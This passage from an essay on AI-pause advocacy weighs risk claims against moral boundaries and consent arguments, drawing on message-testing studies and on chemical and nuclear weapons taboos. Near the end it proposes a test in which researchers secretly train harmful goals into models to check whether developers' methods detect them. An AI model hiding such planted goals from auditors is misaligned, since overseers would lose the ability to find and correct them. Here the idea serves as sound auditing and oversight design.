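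PauseAI can answer that nobody knew which system would be the dangerous one, so it made sense to stop early. This is fair, because a weaker model's clean record is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. But PauseAI will struggle to keep an audience if it gives the same answer after every release. Advocates could guard against this by saying beforehand what they do *not* expect a particular model to do.

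A worse problem is that conclusive proof of the largest risk would come too late to be useful. Advocates therefore depend on smaller incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face shows how much one might help them. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal focus groups and recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei did not convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. In the second round, the firm described the attack instead and found "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

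Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. It is still plausible that people who dismissed a chief executive's prediction as conjecture took an actual break-in more seriously.

Before the attack, extinction did badly as a campaign theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The ranking shows only which messages people preferred, so the extinction messages may still have had an effect. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue.

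### Clear lines and the question of consent

A moral boundary can survive years of uneventful AI releases and is easier to campaign for than a risk claim. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies and needs "one clear, defensible demand".

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, made a related point about war. Two armies can settle on using no gas without discussing it, but a rule allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and against whom. "No superintelligence" is similarly simple as a slogan, but it is harder for inspectors to apply because they cannot see superintelligence approaching. MIRI's draft treaty therefore relies on counting computation instead.

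Some advocates hope that moral disapproval will slow AI development where legislation has not. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, points out that films and novels have taught generations of people to fear artificial minds, so campaigners "don't need to create moral stigma from scratch". Supporters think disapproval could lower the status of AI developers long before a government passed a law.

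The strongest moral argument is that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent, and a company that builds superintelligence would expose everyone. The argument holds even if the risk is small. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If that estimate is ten thousand times too high, the expected toll is still 80,000, and no government would knowingly let a company kill 80,000 people for profit.

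People often impose small risks on strangers. Airlines fly over houses without asking the occupants, and we accept this because the risk is tiny, the public benefits, the law sets limits, and the airline compensates anyone it injures. A superintelligence might also bring great benefits, but nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, and hardly any law currently limits the risk. The comparison therefore supports the principle of consent, but shows that it needs a threshold of risk below which consent is unnecessary.

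Consent is hard to obtain from eight billion people. Like the consensus that scientists wanted for genome editing, it cannot mean unanimity. A patient with an incurable disease might also reasonably complain that she never agreed to go without the medicines AI could produce. In practice, consent has to mean authorisation by legitimate public bodies. That would be better than a decision by a company's board, although the US Congress does not represent people in Kenya.

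The argument still depends on the premise that the risk is not trivial, so by the lifting-condition test it supports a risk-based restriction. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to know whether it is trivial, as sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, then the company cannot know that it is trivial either. The principle then gives a reason to place the burden of proof on the company rather than on the people it might kill. As with the precautionary principle, the advocate still has to describe a plausible way for the disaster to happen.

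### What moral messages do to people

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that tested moral and practical arguments against two data technologies with American adults. The first experiment (2,151 participants) covered crime surveillance, and the other two (1,590 and 1,015) covered algorithms that select job applicants. Some participants read that the technology was harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty. Others read that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

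The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations. Where the experiments or messages gave different results, it shows the range.

| Measure | Moral message | Non-moral message |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the technology | −0.42 to −0.78 | −0.43 to −0.67 |
| Moral conviction about it | +0.16 to +0.55 | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Willingness to compromise in a game for money | −0.16 | −0.06 |

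The moral and practical messages turned people against the technology about equally, but the moral message made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical one made them see it less that way. In the third experiment, participants bargained over a policy with someone they believed held the opposite view, and earned money only if the two chose the same option. Those who had read the moral message conceded a little less and were more likely to support a politician who refused to negotiate. The practical message's small effect in the game could be due to chance, as could its effect on moral conviction in the first experiment.

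These results don't directly compare risk claims with moral boundaries, because the "moral" messages were largely about harm and the "non-moral" ones were about money. By that definition, a warning that AI might kill everyone is a moral message, so someone who sticks carefully to evidence of danger could still produce supporters who won't compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also found that anger and disgust rose with the moral message, whereas fear was unrelated to moral conviction. If that holds for AI, accusing named people of recklessness may harden opinion more than describing a danger would. The findings on emotion were exploratory, and all the measurements were taken right after people read the messages, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

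In the experiments in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, moral appeals worked better than practical ones on people who already saw the issue in moral terms, and worse on everyone else. A moral campaign aimed at committed opponents of AI might therefore lose the larger group whose opposition depends on how well the technology performs.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue. If one party came to regard restrictions as a moral duty, the other might oppose them for that reason alone. PauseAI tries to avoid this by staying non-partisan, and says it will not ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence.

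Moral condemnation can also fall on people who share the critics' fear of AI. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who thinks that companies like Anthropic are building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, announced he was joining Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, replied with one word, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. She may be right that safety researchers make a dangerous company look respectable, but outsiders have little access to unreleased models, and the July statement carried weight because its signatories worked on those models. If everyone worried about AI had refused such jobs, far fewer people would have signed.

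Moral disapproval of AI may spread to harmless uses, since people who object to one use on moral grounds tend to object to others. PauseAI's proposal guards against this by exempting narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images. MIRI's treaty would allow current applications, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up some beneficial future ones.

### Taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons

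Advocates of a moral boundary around superintelligence can point to chemical weapons, which most governments now treat as unthinkable. The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that nothing about gas itself explains why people condemn it more than explosives. Of the American soldiers injured by gas in the First World War, about 2% died, compared with roughly a quarter of other battle casualties. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane defended gas in the 1920s as comparatively humane. Price traces the taboo partly to an 1899 declaration at The Hague, in which diplomats banned gas shells before any army had used them.

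That early ban failed in 1915, when armies began using gas on a large scale. But it gave later diplomats a precedent, and in 1925 governments agreed to ban gas in war again. The major powers mostly kept it off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, though they also feared retaliation. The taboo has reduced the use of chemical weapons but has not ended it, since Iraq used gas in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s.

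Nina Tannenwald makes a similar case in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that protest movements and diplomacy gradually made nuclear weapons seem illegitimate. As early as 1953, according to the minutes of a meeting, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none.

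Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino doubted that ordinary Americans hold a taboo against using nuclear weapons. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), they asked people to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles had only a 45% chance, about half did. Many of those who rejected the nuclear option were worried about its consequences, because they feared it would set a precedent that other countries would follow.

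Sagan and Valentino (2017) then described a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would kill 100,000 civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. The attack was preferred by 56% of respondents, and by 48% when the civilian death toll was two million. The questions were hypothetical, and presidents also have to think about allies, generals and history. Tannenwald's taboo could restrain leaders even if much of the public doesn't share it. But the experiments suggest that a moral boundary weakens when crossing it brings a large advantage.

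A taboo on superintelligence would be harder to sustain than the taboo on gas, because governments and companies expect far more from superintelligence than generals expected from gas. The weapons taboos also had advantages that an AI taboo would lack. People had seen photographs of blinded soldiers and of Hiroshima, armies had other ways to fight, and anyone could recognise a violation. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding lasers and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, as precedents. The CFC treaty is closer to a risk rule than to a taboo, because governments agreed to it on scientific evidence of harm and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

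### Which argument works and which is honest

None of the studies of AI messages compared presenting extinction as a risk with presenting it as a violation of consent, so the evidence doesn't show which would win more support. It does suggest that the most effective message could be one the advocate doesn't fully believe. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because public demand for action on those subjects could lead to laws that also reduce larger risks.

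An advocate who wants to protect children from harmful chatbots can honestly campaign for that, but she misleads people if she presents it as her reason for a ban on superintelligence. This argument may also fail to win a ban, because a legislature could satisfy voters by making chatbots safer for children without restricting superintelligence.

Advocates can test their honesty by asking whether they would drop the restriction if the reason they give in public disappeared. Someone who demands proof of safety, but would oppose a perfectly safe superintelligence because she thinks machines should not surpass people, should state that objection. Likewise, a campaigner who says "never" because it sounds stronger, but would privately accept a ten-year delay, is misleading her supporters. The employees who left extinction out of their July statement pass the test because the danger they did describe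 is enough to justify the tools they asked for.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist and co-author of the surveys on the moralization of AI, thinks that people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence. He is wary of rules that people hold whatever the consequences, because majorities in many countries have condemned homosexuality based on such rules. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, his former student Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) raises a more specific worry, that the critics' contribution will be lost. Inzlicht's advice fits the consent argument well, since whether a system violates the principle of consent depends on evidence.

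### A principle with published conditions

PauseAI already combines a moral principle with conditions for lifting the restriction. It would allow developers to train more powerful systems once they can guarantee the systems' safety and the public can control them democratically. PauseAI says that if nobody ever solves the alignment problem, nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI US has similar conditions, which Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* describes as representative oversight and safe development.

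If regulators took the word "guaranteed" literally, they could never lift the pause, because nobody can guarantee that even an aeroplane is safe. A usable condition would state how much risk is acceptable, what evidence would count and who would judge it. For example, independent researchers could secretly train harmful goals into a series of increasingly capable models. The developer's methods would have to find nearly all of these goals before a regulator allowed the next step, and a legislature would then vote on whether to take it. Passing would not prove safety, since the researchers might fail to imitate the goals that arise by accident, but both sides would know in advance what the test was.

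Publishing such conditions would not ensure that people respected them. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government shut down its oldest reactors for a three-month moratorium, and they never restarted. Opposition to nuclear power in Germany had begun decades before the accident, and many supporters of the moratorium already wanted the reactors closed. A pause on AI would attract similar supporters, including people who fear for their jobs or object to AI on principle. In *Pause World*, Elmore expects that during a pause people would shift from asking how much they can build to asking how much they should. That is a reasonable question for a democracy, but companies that accepted the pause on safety grounds could reasonably feel cheated if it became a new condition for lifting the pause.

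A restriction is probably more likely to outlive its reasons if its supporters joined out of moral conviction, given how such people judge compromise and procedure. Advocates could reduce this risk by repeating the conditions as often as the principle, and by admitting publicly when developers have met one of them. An expiry date would also help, but when a danger cannot be undone, it is risky to let a ban lapse because a legislature fails to act. A fixed date for a public vote, with the restriction staying in force until the vote takes place, would avoid that risk and still require supporters to defend the restriction.
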